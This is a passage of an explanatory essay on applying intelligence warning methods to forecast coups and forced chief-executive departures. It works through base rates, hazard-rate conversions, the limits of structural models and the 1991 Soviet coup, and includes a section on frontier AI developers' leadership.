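# Indicators and warning for sudden changes of leadership or control in organisations

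## What warning analysis is and what it watches for

Indications and warning is the branch of intelligence analysis that looks for signs that someone is preparing a surprise act, so that people who can respond learn of it in time. British and American intelligence officers developed it in the late 1940s to detect preparations for a Soviet attack. Analysts can use the same method to watch for abrupt changes of control in organisations, from the overthrow of a government to the dismissal of a company's chief executive.

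Suppose a company has five directors, including its chief executive, and a large customer employs an analyst to watch it. In January she lists what directors would probably do before removing him: take outside legal advice, meet without him, sound out a successor and stop defending him in public. In March a newspaper reports that two directors have hired a law firm the company has never used. In April the board holds an unscheduled meeting while the chief executive is abroad, and the chair, who used to praise him in every interview, gives one without mentioning him. Each of these events has an innocent explanation, and the analyst could easily be wrong about what they mean together. After comparing them with her list, she tells the customer's head of purchasing that the board is probably preparing to remove the chief executive, that she cannot say when, and that now is the time to look for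 a second supplier.

### The basic terms

The entries on her list are indicators. An indicator is an observable event, named in advance, that is more likely if someone is preparing a given change than if no one is. An indication is an actual observation that matches an indicator, such as the newspaper's report about the law firm. Cynthia Grabo, a career US warning analyst, insists in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) on this distinction between what an analyst expects and what has happened, and complains that non-specialists blur it. She says almost anything can be an indication, including a confirmed fact, a fragment of a report, or even an absence, like the chair's silence. She also separates doubt about whether a report is true from doubt about what a true report means. The newspaper may be wrong about the law firm, or it may be right but the lawyers are there for a tax dispute.

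Specialists differ on how strict an indicator should be. Grabo defines it as a step that the adversary should or may take. *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Patton's insider account of the American system, narrows it to a major action that the Soviets must take before they are ready for war. A board has to take few such steps. It needs a valid vote and someone to run the company the next morning, but nearly everything else on the analyst's list is optional. Grabo's earlier monograph, *Warning Intelligence* (1987), likewise argues that a state has to take few political steps before it attacks, and that it can fake or conceal them more easily than troop movements. A change of control in a company is almost entirely political in this sense, so its indicators start out weaker than the military ones officers designed the method for.

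Intent is a decision or settled disposition, by people able to act, to bring the change about. Capability is the votes, legal powers, money or force they need to carry it out. Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate only what an enemy can do, not what he intends. Grabo accepts the rule for a commander in the field but rejects it for anyone advising a government, because governments want to know what will happen and blame their analysts when nobody told them. She also links capability to intent, since states rarely pay for a huge build-up of forces that they do not expect to use. A sudden build-up is therefore often the best single sign of intent.

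That link is weaker in a boardroom. In the invented company, any three of the five directors can probably remove the chief executive at any time, so holding three votes is no evidence of whether they mean to use them. Patton saw the equivalent problem in local military standoffs, where forces may already be as ready as they will ever be although no one has taken the political decision to attack. He wrote that indicator lists then help little beyond showing where to look for evidence of the decision. Capability becomes informative again when someone has to acquire it, for instance when an investor starts buying voting shares or a new director changes the balance of the board.

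A strategic warning is a judgement that an act is probable, made early enough for people to prepare but without giving a date. A tactical warning is a judgement that a specific act is about to happen. The analyst's advice in April was strategic. If she learned on a Tuesday evening that the directors had called a vote for Wednesday morning, her warning would be tactical, and the purchasing department could do almost nothing with it.

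Strategic and tactical warning have been defined in conflicting ways. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that during the Cold War tactical warning meant notice that the enemy had already begun hostilities, and that it was the responsibility of military operators rather than intelligence. Some later writers put strategic warning at six months to two years ahead and tactical warning at days to weeks. Others distinguish them by the breadth of the threat or the seniority of the person who receives the message. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, recommended phasing out both terms and defining warning instead as a mission, a communication and a mindset. He divides the mission into four functions, from exploring the range of threats to persuading those with authority to act. He is right that the terms cause confusion, but they are still useful for changes of control, because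 an analyst may have good grounds to say that a board wants its chief executive gone without having any basis for predicting the week it will happen.

### How warning differs from ordinary forecasting

Warning analysis, like weather forecasting, estimates the chance of a future event, but it deals with people, who can hide their plans, mislead others and change their minds. Directors who plan to remove a chief executive usually keep it secret, because if he knew he could lobby their colleagues or call on friendly shareholders. Grabo notes that quite simple ruses work, such as an offer of negotiations on the eve of an attack. A public statement of full confidence in the chief executive can deceive in the same way. No one can prove in advance that an event will happen if it depends on human decisions. Grabo says this even of the last week of August 1939, when nearly everyone in Europe expected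 war.

Grabo also treats it as an axiom that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and he knows that he has been warned. Her example is the Chinese intervention in the Korean War. American forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October 1950, and on 15 November an interagency committee reached a judgement that, in her view, gave substantial warning of a major intervention. When the Chinese offensive began on 26 November, no one had ordered the Allied advance to halt or prepared defences against such an attack. She counts this as a failure of warning despite the committee's judgement. Proctor also cites John Bird, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who said that warning that comes too late is not warning.

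A warning can be useful without being precise. Jack Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper from the CIA's school of analysis, argues that the purpose of warning is to limit damage, and that avoiding every surprise is an unrealistic standard. He compares a government to a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still fit lights, locks and an alarm. He acknowledges that the householder pays for these precautions without ever knowing whether anyone would have tried to break in.

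Writers on warning disagree about whether analysts should focus on the worst case or on what is probable. Euan Davis, in *A Watchman for All Seasons*, describes the warning analyst as the advocate of the worst case. In his hypothetical crisis, a large state threatens a small neighbour that has a defence pact with the United States. The political analyst asks which domestic groups the threats are meant to please, and the economic analyst works out how long the supplies will take to assemble. The warning analyst asks whether the quarrel might be cover for an attack on the United States, and checks where the submarines are and whether anyone is crating art treasures and moving them out of the capital. Proctor's seven principles of warning also include a focus on possibilities over probabilities. Grabo, however, calls warning an assessment of probabilities and wants analysts to state them as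 realistically as they can.

The two views are compatible if the analyst uses imagination to decide what to look for and probability to decide what to report. The right balance depends on the stakes. A small chance of nuclear attack justified a great deal of watching and some false alarms. A company's customer has less to lose and will stop listening to warnings after fewer false alarms.

### Where the method came from

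Warning analysis took shape after the Communist coup in Prague in February 1948, which led British and American analysts to look for signs that the Red Army would move to seize Berlin. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a history of the early American, British and Canadian systems, British analysts drew up a checklist for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany and passed it to the Americans, who produced a much longer one with 112 indicators. The Joint Intelligence Committee in London cut that list to 81. Although a coup had prompted the alarm, the lists covered preparations for war rather than coups.

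The State Department suggested a Watch Committee in early 1949, but the CIA resisted, saying the task was its own. Officials were still negotiating a charter when North Korea attacked the South in June 1950. By the end of that year the United States had a formal interagency Watch Committee, which was ordered to report weekly on signs of hostile Soviet or Communist intentions. In 1954 the committee gained a permanent office and staff, the National Indications Center. Some officials feared from the beginning that fixed lists of indicators would make analysts work mechanically.

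Patton says that each week a staff of 25 screened incoming reports over the weekend, the agencies held their own meetings on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the committee met for two or three hours and drafted its conclusions at the table. The printed report went out on Friday. He admits that the procedure was ponderous, but says it taught people from rival agencies to argue things out together, and that in a crisis they sometimes got a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being summoned. However, *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), an internal CIA memorandum, records much criticism of a "least common denominator approach" to joint judgements. In March 1975 a Strategic Warning Staff with ten analysts took over the work.

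Grabo was a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its 25 years. The Defense Intelligence Agency published her *Handbook of Warning Intelligence* as a classified document in the summer of 1972, and two more classified volumes followed by 1974. The Joint Military Intelligence College condensed all three into *Anticipating Surprise*, which it released to the public in 2002. A complete declassified edition of the *Handbook of Warning Intelligence* came out in 2015.

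It is hard to judge the method's record. Grabo credits analysts who used indicators with forecasting both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention. In an earlier monograph, she wrote that the North Korean attack largely surprised the agencies. Both statements may be true, because she believed that a minority of analysts usually got such crises right while the majority in every agency got them wrong. But Euan Davis mentions repeated warnings about North Korea during the year before the invasion. If analysts warn all year, the last warning before a June attack will look like a forecast, so successes of this kind prove little without a count of the false alarms.

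The founders of warning analysis were concerned with national security, not changes of leadership in companies. Grabo lists a coup in Bolivia and the assassination of a head of state among the events a government wants to foresee, but reserves the term "warning intelligence" mainly for military and terrorist threats. In 1975, the official American definition of strategic warning covered only military action by the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China and North Korea. Applying the method to cabinets and companies extends it beyond its original purpose and requires separate evidence.

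### Changes of control, and who can bring them about

A change of control is a change in who can direct an organisation. It comes in several forms, which sometimes overlap:

- In a coup, soldiers, police or officials remove a government by force or the threat of it.
- In a board dismissal, a company's directors vote the chief executive out.
- In a forced resignation, the leader announces the exit, but pressure from the board, the owners or the state, or a scandal, has left no real choice. Dismissals and forced resignations together are forced departures, and the press release often gives an outsider no way to tell one from the other.
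- In a legal restructuring, the organisation changes its charter or legal form so that different people hold the deciding votes. The leader may stay exactly where he was.
- In a purchase, a buyer acquires the business, or enough voting shares to choose the board.
- In a state intervention, a government takes a company over, installs its own manager or forces the owners to sell.

For companies, the analyst has to know who is legally able to act. The details vary by country and by charter, but the outline is fairly constant. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can normally dismiss him by majority vote. He may also sit on the board, usually with one vote like every other director. His contract may entitle him to a large payment if he leaves, but it seldom prevents the board from dismissing him.

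Shareholders usually cannot dismiss a chief executive directly, so those who want a change have to elect new directors or, where the law and the charter allow it, remove the current ones before their terms end. Their power to do this depends on their share of the votes, which may differ a good deal from their share of the money invested. Some companies issue one class of share with ten votes and another with one, and a founder who keeps the ten-vote shares can own a small part of the company and still decide who sits on its board. An analyst who notices angry investors but has not checked the share classes may warn of a dismissal that those investors lack the votes to force.

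In some companies a foundation or trust has final control, either because it holds most of the votes or because the charter lets it appoint directors. Its trustees may have no financial stake, so the share price may not influence them. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have such an arrangement.

Courts generally act only when somebody brings a case. A judge can set aside a board vote that broke the rules on notice, delay a merger, bar a person from serving as a director, or appoint an administrator to run an insolvent company. Governments have wider powers but use them less often. They can block a purchase or order a sale, and in closely supervised industries such as banking, a regulator may declare a person unfit to run the firm. Staff, lenders and big customers have no vote on the chief executive, but they can change the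 minds of those who do by threatening to leave or to call in a loan.

### Who needs the warning

Most outsiders want time to prepare for a change of control, which they can rarely prevent and have no wish to. An employee may be about to accept a job, or to exchange salary for shares whose value depends on the present leadership. A customer may need months to qualify a second supplier, copy its data out of the company's systems, or find out whether its contract survives a sale. Investors may want to vote or reduce their positions, though many countries forbid them to trade on a tip from inside the boardroom. A regulator may want written confirmation of promises the departing chief executive made in person, or may need staff ready to review a merger. A government that buys an essential service from the company has to keep it running whoever is in charge, and a government watching a foreign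 capital for a coup may need to evacuate its citizens.

These people need different amounts of lead time, the interval between the warning and the event. An investor can sell listed shares in minutes, so even a tactical warning may be valuable. The customer in the invented example needed the strategic warning in April, even though it gave no date for the event.

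## Defining the event and setting a starting probability

In April the customer's analyst advised that the board was probably preparing to remove the chief executive. If he is still in his post at Christmas, the head of purchasing may conclude that she was wrong, and she may answer that the directors were preparing to remove him but changed their minds. They cannot settle the argument, because she never said what event would prove her right or by when. Before she estimates a probability, she has to write a question that a stranger could later answer from public records.

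### Writing the question

The question might be, "Will the company announce between 1 May and 31 October that its chief executive has left or will leave the post?" This wording specifies the organisation, the change, the closing date and whose announcement decides the answer. The question should also name the legal entity, because a group may have a holding company, an operating company and a foundation above both, and a leader can lose a position in one while keeping those in the others.

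Whether a forecast proves correct can depend on whether the event is defined as the announcement or the departure. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) describes the exit of Ray Irani from Occidental Petroleum, which the company announced in October 2010 and carried out at its annual meeting in May 2011. A forecast that he would go by the end of 2010 would have been right if the announcement counted and wrong if the departure did. For most outsiders the announcement is the better choice, since it is public and has a clear date.

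Exits that companies call resignations are the hardest to classify. In August 2024 Starbucks announced that Laxman Narasimhan was "stepping down" as chief executive with immediate effect. A day later it stated in a regulatory filing that it had terminated him "without cause", according to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a study by exechange, a firm that researches such exits. Few cases become clear so quickly. US rules require listed companies to report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but not to give the reason. The analyst should therefore ask separately whether the chief executive leaves, which she can check in public records, and whether the board forced him out, which she needs to judge by a test chosen in advance.

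A leader's exit should count as the event whether the successor is permanent or interim. An interim's own departure needs separate treatment because it can be mistaken for a dismissal. Gentry and colleagues found that one research dataset recorded a dismissal at the chipmaker AMD when Thomas Seifert, an interim chief executive, had returned to his old job as finance chief and resigned from that some months later. To avoid such cases, *Data on departure reasons in US CEO turnover over fiscal years 1992-2020* leaves out interim chief executives who served less than two years.

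The question needs a minimum period to deal with quick reinstatements. Political scientists faced the same problem in counting coups. In the codebook for the standard dataset, which comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Powell and Thyne call a coup successful only if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By that rule, OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 was a failed attempt, because the company reversed it within about five days. An employee who wanted warning of turmoil would still want it to count, but a customer who cared only about who would run the company the following year would not. The analyst can serve both by asking about attempts and lasting changes separately.

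### How often coups happen

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable cases over a stated period. Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive, which excludes popular uprisings and plots that never reach open action. *coups and regimes*, a self-published analysis of their data, counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. A related text, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, dates the successes to 1950–2024. The period covers more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there were about 4 attempts and 2 successful coups per 100 country-years.

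These totals are provisional. On 29 August 2026 Powell and Thyne added that day's attempt in Niger and announced that updates in the following weeks would bring substantial revisions. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta in the capital for several hours before the defence ministry claimed to have regained control. If the junta did keep power, this adds one failed attempt to the totals.

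The global average is a poor starting point for most countries. In the table in *coups and regimes*, eleven countries account for 154 of the 491 coup attempts, nearly a third. Bolivia has had 23 attempts, 11 of them successful, while Venezuela has had 13, all of which failed. An analyst assessing one country should start from the rate in countries with a similar history and government, although the smaller group will give a noisier rate.

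The count of past coups also depends on the definition. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Its count of realised coups is nearly twice Powell and Thyne's count of successes. The few extra years can explain only a small part of the gap, so the rest presumably comes from what each team counts as a coup.

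The success rate of about one half also applies only to attempts that were openly launched. If the conspiracies recorded by the Cline Center are included, the share that ended in a realised coup falls from 54% to 41%. The true figure for plots must be lower still, because many collapse before outsiders hear of them. An analyst who has evidence of a plot but has seen no troops move should not assume that it has an even chance of succeeding.

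### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Researchers can count chief executives' exits fairly easily, but they disagree about which ones were forced. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, studied companies in the main US share indices from 1993 to 2011 and found 2,727 exits of all kinds in 23,399 years of service, or 11.7% a year. They identified forced exits with Parrino's widely used 1997 rules, which rely on press reports, the chief executive's age and the time between announcement and exit. The rate of forced exits was 2.8% a year in their statistical model and 3.0% in the raw counts.

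Gentry and colleagues had people read the news coverage and company filings on 4,141 departures and sort them into eight categories, including death, illness, retirement, dismissal for poor performance and dismissal for personal misconduct. They told the coders to assume that an exit was voluntary unless they found enough evidence that it was not. The result was 1,023 dismissals in 19 years. That is 25% of all departures, or 30% after removing the cases with no information and those marked "other", a category that includes mergers and interim chief executives. (Their summary table gives 25% next to the smaller total, which does not agree with their own counts.)

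The paper gives no yearly dismissal rate, but its figures suggest that the rate is probably between 2.4% and 3.6%. The lower figure assumes that all 2,243 companies were in the database for the full 19 years, which makes it too low because many were present for only part of that time. The higher figure comes from dividing by the 1,500 or so companies in the index at any one time, and is probably too high. The number of dismissals also varied from year to year, with 34 in 2003 and 73 in 2008. A later edition, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021), covers more years.

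Gentry and colleagues compared their coding with three datasets used in earlier papers and found disagreement in 10% to 25% of cases about whether an exit was a dismissal. Irani, for example, was 75 and stayed on as executive chairman, so a rule based on age and board membership would classify his exit as an ordinary retirement, as one of the datasets did. But large investors had been demanding change, and a year later he failed to win enough votes to remain a director.

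exechange uses a broader test. It scores each exit on nine criteria, such as short notice, a short tenure, a missing explanation or a weak share price, and treats a score of 8 or more out of 10 as forced. On that test 33% of 2,705 departures from the 3,000 largest listed US companies between 2017 and 2025 were forced. The share ranged from 18.7% in 2017 to 41.6% in 2024, and was 39.8% in 2025. In numbers, that was 48 forced exits in 2017 and 134 in 2024, or about 1.6% and 4.5% of the companies. Because a weak share price raises the score, no one can use these figures to test whether a weak share price leads to dismissal.

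Jenter and Lewellen also tried to do without the label altogether. They reasoned that some chief executives leave however well the company is doing, and that the exit rate among the best performers shows how many. Any higher rate among worse performers must then come from the poor performance, whether the board acted or the chief executive gave up. If P(all) is the exit rate at a given level of performance and P(other) is the rate among the best performers, then

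P(performance-induced) = (P(all) − P(other)) / (1 − P(other)).

The denominator allows for people who would have left that year both because of performance and for other reasons. In one version of the model, the exit rate was 18.7% in the worst tenth of companies and 7.7% in the best tenth. The rate of performance-induced exits in the worst tenth was therefore (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 12% a year. Averaged over all companies, this method gives a rate of 4.4% a year. A second method, which allows for a few performance-induced exits even among the best performers, gives 6.4%.

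These rates are higher than any of the forced rates, partly because they include people who left before anyone forced them out. They also exclude chief executives whom boards dismissed over a scandal while business was good. This may not matter to an analyst who wants to know whether the chief executive will still be there next year. The forced rates are better for judging what the directors intend, although they probably miss some dismissals that both sides agreed to present as retirements.

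| What counts | Period | Share of exits | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, by Parrino's rules (Jenter and Lewellen) | 1993–2010 | 24% | 2.8–3.0% |
| Dismissed, from news and filings (Gentry and colleagues) | 2000–2018 | 25–30% | roughly 2.4–3.6% |
| Score of 8 or more (exechange) | 2017–2025 | 33% | roughly 3.3% |
| Performance-induced (Jenter and Lewellen) | 1993–2011 | 38–55% | 4.4–6.4% |
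| Any exit (Jenter and Lewellen) | 1993–2011 | 100% | 11.7% |

Older studies that Jenter and Lewellen list classed as few as 13% of exits as forced. But the table's three direct attempts to count forced departures all give about 3% a year, so 3% is a reasonable default for a large listed American company.

Recent figures for all exits are close to the older ones. *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026), by the executive recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates, counts 59 CEO departures at S&P 500 companies in 2025, or about 12%. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025), which counts announcements, projected 13% for the same year.

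None of these rates covers every change of control. Gentry and colleagues put departures that follow mergers in the "other" category, and exechange excludes them, so anyone also concerned about an acquisition needs a separate estimate of its probability.

### Converting a yearly rate to another period

The analyst's question runs for six months, while the base rates are yearly. To convert them she can use the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate stays constant, the probability of at least one event within a time T is

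P = 1 − exp(−λT),

where λ is the hazard rate and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the yearly probability is 10%. Setting P to 0.10 and T to one year gives λ = −ln(0.90), or about 0.105 a year. For one month T is 1/12, so P = 1 − exp(−0.105/12), which is about 0.9%. Dividing 10% by twelve gives 0.8%, and for small risks over short periods this shortcut does little harm.

Adding up monthly probabilities to get an annual one fails for larger risks. With a 10% chance every month, the sum over a year would be 120%, which is impossible. The chance of getting through all twelve months without the event is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so the chance that it happens within the year is about 72%.

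For the analyst's six-month question, a yearly rate of 11.7% for any exit becomes about 6%, and a yearly rate of 3% for forced exits becomes about 1.5%. Those are her starting probabilities if the company resembles the ones in the databases and she knows nothing else about it. She takes account of what she has learned about the lawyers and the unscheduled meeting later, when she weighs the indications.

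The constant hazard is a simplifying assumption. Jenter and Lewellen estimate that the yearly chance of a forced exit falls from 4.6% in a chief executive's second year to 3.3% in the seventh and eighth and 1.0% from the seventeenth year on. They suspect that much of this fall comes from the classification rules, which tend to count exits near retirement age as voluntary. Their own measure falls much less, from 7.0% to 5.3%. The risk can also cluster around particular dates within a year, but the formula spreads it evenly.

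### How much structural models add

A structural model predicts from slow-moving facts, such as a country's type of government or a company's returns over three years, rather than from reports of what particular people are doing. The best-known political example comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) compared countries shortly before a civil war or collapse of democracy between 1955 and 2003 with stable countries from the same year and region. With only four variables (type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and state-led discrimination), the model distinguished the two groups more than 80% of the time, two years ahead.

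Accuracy of 80% is impressive, but most of a model's alarms can still be false when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose an equally accurate model for coups flags 80% of the country-years with an attempt and correctly clears 80% of those without one. With a base rate of 4%, 1,000 country-years contain 40 attempts, and the model flags 32 of them. It also flags 192 of the 960 country-years without an attempt, so only 32 of its 224 flags, or 14%, are correct. A flag therefore raises the estimated probability of an attempt from 4% to 14%, which is well worth having, even though six out of seven flags are false alarms.

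Palepu made a similar criticism of takeover research in *Predicting Takeover Targets* (1986). Earlier researchers had built and tested their models on samples in which about half the companies were takeover targets, although targets are a small minority in any year. In a half-and-half sample, 80% of the alarms from the invented model above would be correct, instead of 14%. Palepu also objected that researchers chose the cut-off for an alarm arbitrarily. When he tested his own model on a realistic population of companies, it identified about four-fifths of the targets, but only by flagging more than half of all the companies. Very few of the flagged companies received a bid, so an investor who bought them all would have gained little.

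Overall accuracy can also mislead when the event is rare. CoupCast, which the One Earth Future foundation ran for several years, published a monthly coup risk for each country. If the average risk per country is 4% a year, the monthly risk is about 0.3%, so a forecaster who said "no coup" for every country every month would be right more than 99% of the time without ever giving a warning. A useful test therefore measures how often the event followed when the model gave a high risk. It uses data from a later period that the model's builders had not used, with the event as rare as it really is.

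The evidence for companies suggests a gain of similar size. In Jenter and Lewellen's model, the annual chance of a forced exit rises from 2.8% on average to 7.3% for a company whose share returns are worse than 95% of its peers'. That is about two and a half times the average risk, but more than nine in ten of those chief executives still get through the year without being forced out. These figures come from the same years used to fit the model, so it might predict new cases less well. Gentry and colleagues ran one model of dismissal on their own data and on three older datasets, and found that the strength of the link with share performance and with analysts' downgrades varied between datasets.

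### Why AI companies give only a weak base rate

The obvious comparison group for a frontier AI developer is other frontier AI developers, but there are very few of them. Suppose an analyst counts six companies over five years, or 30 company-years, and finds one forced departure of a chief executive. Her estimate is 3.3% a year. But if the true rate were 1%, she would still have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one such departure, and if it were 12%, she would have about a 13% chance of seeing no more than one. With so little data, she can hardly tell whether the job is very secure or very risky.

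If the one case is Altman's dismissal and she applies the seven-day rule, her total falls to zero. Even at a true rate of 10% a year, she would have a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 30 company-years, so a total of zero would not mean there is no risk. Adding smaller developers would give her more company-years, but people could dispute which companies belong. The cases are also not independent, because these companies share investors, compete for the same staff and react to the same news. She can therefore learn less from 30 company-years of their history than from 30 at unrelated firms.

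A larger group gives a steadier number, but then the choice of group decides the answer:

- For all large listed US companies, the forced rate is about 3% a year.
- For chief executives in their second year it is 4.6%, and for those with seventeen years or more it is 1.0%.
- For companies with very poor share returns it is about 7%.
- For the 3,000 largest listed companies in 2024, on exechange's broader test, it is about 4.5%.

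Each group resembles an AI developer in some respects. An experienced founder running a young company might belong with the long-serving chief executives, since Jenter and Lewellen find forced exits less common among founders. But they also find founders no less likely than others to leave because of poor performance, and they suspect boards seldom fire founders openly. Having a founder as chief executive is therefore a reason to lower the estimate only for the question about forced exits.

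Industry figures are just as hard to use. Russell Reynolds Associates counted 40 departures of technology chief executives in 2024 and 20 in 2025 across the share indices it tracks worldwide. One of the firm's consultants suggested that boards were reluctant to change leaders while investment was growing quickly and strategy was changing fast. An analyst using the 2024 rate would have set a starting probability twice as high as one using the 2025 rate. Total departures across all industries have also swung. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley and Combe, 2026) counts 101 departures worldwide in the first half of 2026, the lowest first-half figure in nine years of data, straight after a record year.

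Whichever of these groups is used, the databases cover listed companies, whereas some AI developers are private or answer to a foundation or trust. It is hard to say whether this difference raises or lowers the risk. Trustees may tolerate poor results for longer than shareholders would, but they may also remove someone over a disagreement that shareholders would ignore.

The sensible course is to start from the large group, adjust for one or two features whose effect someone has measured, and report a range. For the forced departure of an AI developer's chief executive within a year, a range of about 2% to 7% is defensible, with 3% or 4% as a single figure if the reader needs one. Over six months, the range is roughly 1% to 3.5%. These ranges are judgements based on the figures above, and no one has tested them on these companies. The analyst can later compare them with the probabilities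 implied by prediction markets.

She should also write down why she chose her figure. If she starts at 7% because the company has done badly, she has already counted its poor results and must not count them again as a sign that the board is about to act.

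## Judging whether anyone intends to act

The analyst's starting probability of about 1.5% for a forced departure within six months doesn't reflect who sits on this board or what they want. To adjust it, she has to judge intent. She lists everyone who could force the change and works out how each of them sees the choice. Then she looks for acts that would make little sense unless someone intended to force the change.

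### Who could act, and why they might

The list should contain combinations of people, because one person can rarely bring about a change of control alone. The invented company has four directors besides the chief executive, and any three of them can remove him, so there are four possible trios. If one director is his oldest friend and will never vote against him, only one trio remains, and any of its members can stop the dismissal by refusing. The analyst should then pay most attention to the most reluctant of the three, even if another director is angrier and easier to find out about.

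For each person, the analyst asks what he wants, what he holds against the leader, what he could do short of removing him, and what he loses by waiting. A director may despise the chief executive and still leave him alone, because the board can get what it wants by cutting his budget or because his contract runs out in the spring. Intent is more likely when milder remedies have failed and delay makes success harder. For example, if the chief executive is about to add a loyal sixth director to the board, his opponents need three votes out of five today but will need four out of six once she joins.

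The analyst can sort acts by how costly they are. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo describes a theory that observers should ignore costless acts, since people with harmless intentions could perform them as easily as people with hostile ones. In this theory, an act is costly if it uses up resources that no one can recover, or severely limits what the person can do later. The chair's silence about the chief executive is costless. A signed agreement with an outsider to serve as interim chief executive costs money and would cause a crisis if it leaked, and directors would be unlikely to sign one to settle a tax dispute. Hiring the law firm falls between the two.

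### Why behaviour is a poor guide to intent

Ephraim Kam, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, asked in *Surprise Attack* (1988) why states so often fail to foresee an attack when they can see the enemy preparing. One reason is that the same preparations can serve different purposes. A government may send troops to a border to invade, to strengthen its hand in negotiations or to guard against an invasion by its neighbour. Directors may likewise hire lawyers to dismiss the chief executive or to negotiate his new contract.

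The intent may also not exist yet. Leaders often prepare first and decide later, and their decision may depend on what the other side does in the meantime. Until then, even a spy at their meetings could report only that they were undecided. Once they decide, very few people know, and the leaders can reverse the decision overnight without leaving any trace visible to outsiders.

Analysts also fill gaps in the evidence with their own idea of what a sensible opponent would do. In 1940 Norway's foreign minister, Halvdan Koht, expected Germany to deliver an ultimatum before it attacked, because he thought it had done so in the crises over Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland. He did not doubt that Germany could invade, but because no ultimatum came, he was not convinced that it intended to.

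The analyst can guard against some of these errors by writing down at least two explanations for each act and what she would expect to see next if each were true. For example, if the lawyers are there for a new contract, the company's pay consultants should be busy too.

### When the capability already exists

A lack of visible preparations is weaker evidence against a boardroom or palace coup than against an invasion. If satellites show an army's tanks in their sheds and its hospitals empty, a large invasion tomorrow is very unlikely. But a board majority already has its votes and a palace guard already has its weapons, so the last step before either acts may be a telephone call. A company's directors may therefore dismiss the chief executive tomorrow even if an outsider sees no preparations today.

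Evidence of intent has to come from grievances and coalition-building: who has fallen out with the leader, who has started meeting whom, and whether former opponents have begun to act together. Much of this evidence is talk, which people can fake or deny. Alliances between people who usually disagree are more informative because each side has to give up something it wants. If one director has always wanted lower spending and another higher, and each starts voting for the other's proposals, they probably share a goal that matters more to them than spending.

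### Why plotters stay few and silent

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting other units and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters mainly need to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, so they head for the broadcasting station even though it has little military value.

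Singh's account helps to explain the secrecy. An officer who hears of a plot early has little reason to commit himself and a good reason to report it. He will probably fall into line once the coup seems to be succeeding, so the plotters gain little by telling him in advance. Suppose each person they approach has a 10% chance of informing on them. The chance that at least one informs is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, if they approach two people, and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if they approach ten. They do best to recruit only the few whose help they need in the first hours. For an outsider, finding no sign of a plot among ordinary officers is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

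Some of this applies to boardrooms. If directors sound out a colleague about replacing the chief executive, he can warn the chief executive, and if he joins them and the vote fails, he may lose his seat. Directors who want a change therefore have a reason to approach only as many colleagues as they need for a majority.

But a board vote has a known threshold and a binding result. Once three of the five directors have voted for dismissal, they do not need to make the others believe that they have won. The penalty for failure is also far milder than prison or execution, so directors may talk more freely. They usually need lawyers and a successor, any of whom may leak the plan. Coordination of the kind Singh describes is more likely to begin after the vote, when staff, investors and lenders watch one another as they decide whether to accept the result. This reasoning is by analogy, and testing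 it would require collecting boardroom cases.

### Moscow, November 1990 to May 1991

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a good test of the procedure because the United States has since declassified much of what its analysts wrote beforehand. In early 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was trying to hold together a country whose republics wanted to govern themselves. The most important republic was Russia, led by Boris Yeltsin. Gorbachev depended on the heads of the army, the Communist Party and the KGB, the security service, and many of them blamed him for the crisis. On 19 August an emergency committee announced that Gorbachev was ill and that it was taking power (Savranskaya, 2011, *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*). Its leaders were holding him under house arrest at his villa in Crimea. Demonstrators surrounded the tanks outside the Russian parliament, key army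 units disobeyed their orders, and by 21 August the coup was collapsing.

In November 1990, nine months before the attempt, American analysts put the chance of any military intervention over the following year at one in five or less, in an estimate the agency later reprinted in *At Cold War's End*. They considered a coup the least likely form of intervention, partly because the plotters would have to coordinate many units in secret. They thought it more likely that the central government would call in the army to impose martial law in selected areas.

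By late April the CIA's Soviet specialists were much more worried. On 25 April they finished "The Soviet Cauldron", a memorandum for the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. They argued that hardliners might move to reassert control "with or without Gorbachev" and that a coup would probably fail, according to Benjamin Fischer's summary in *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, the CIA's own collection of such documents.

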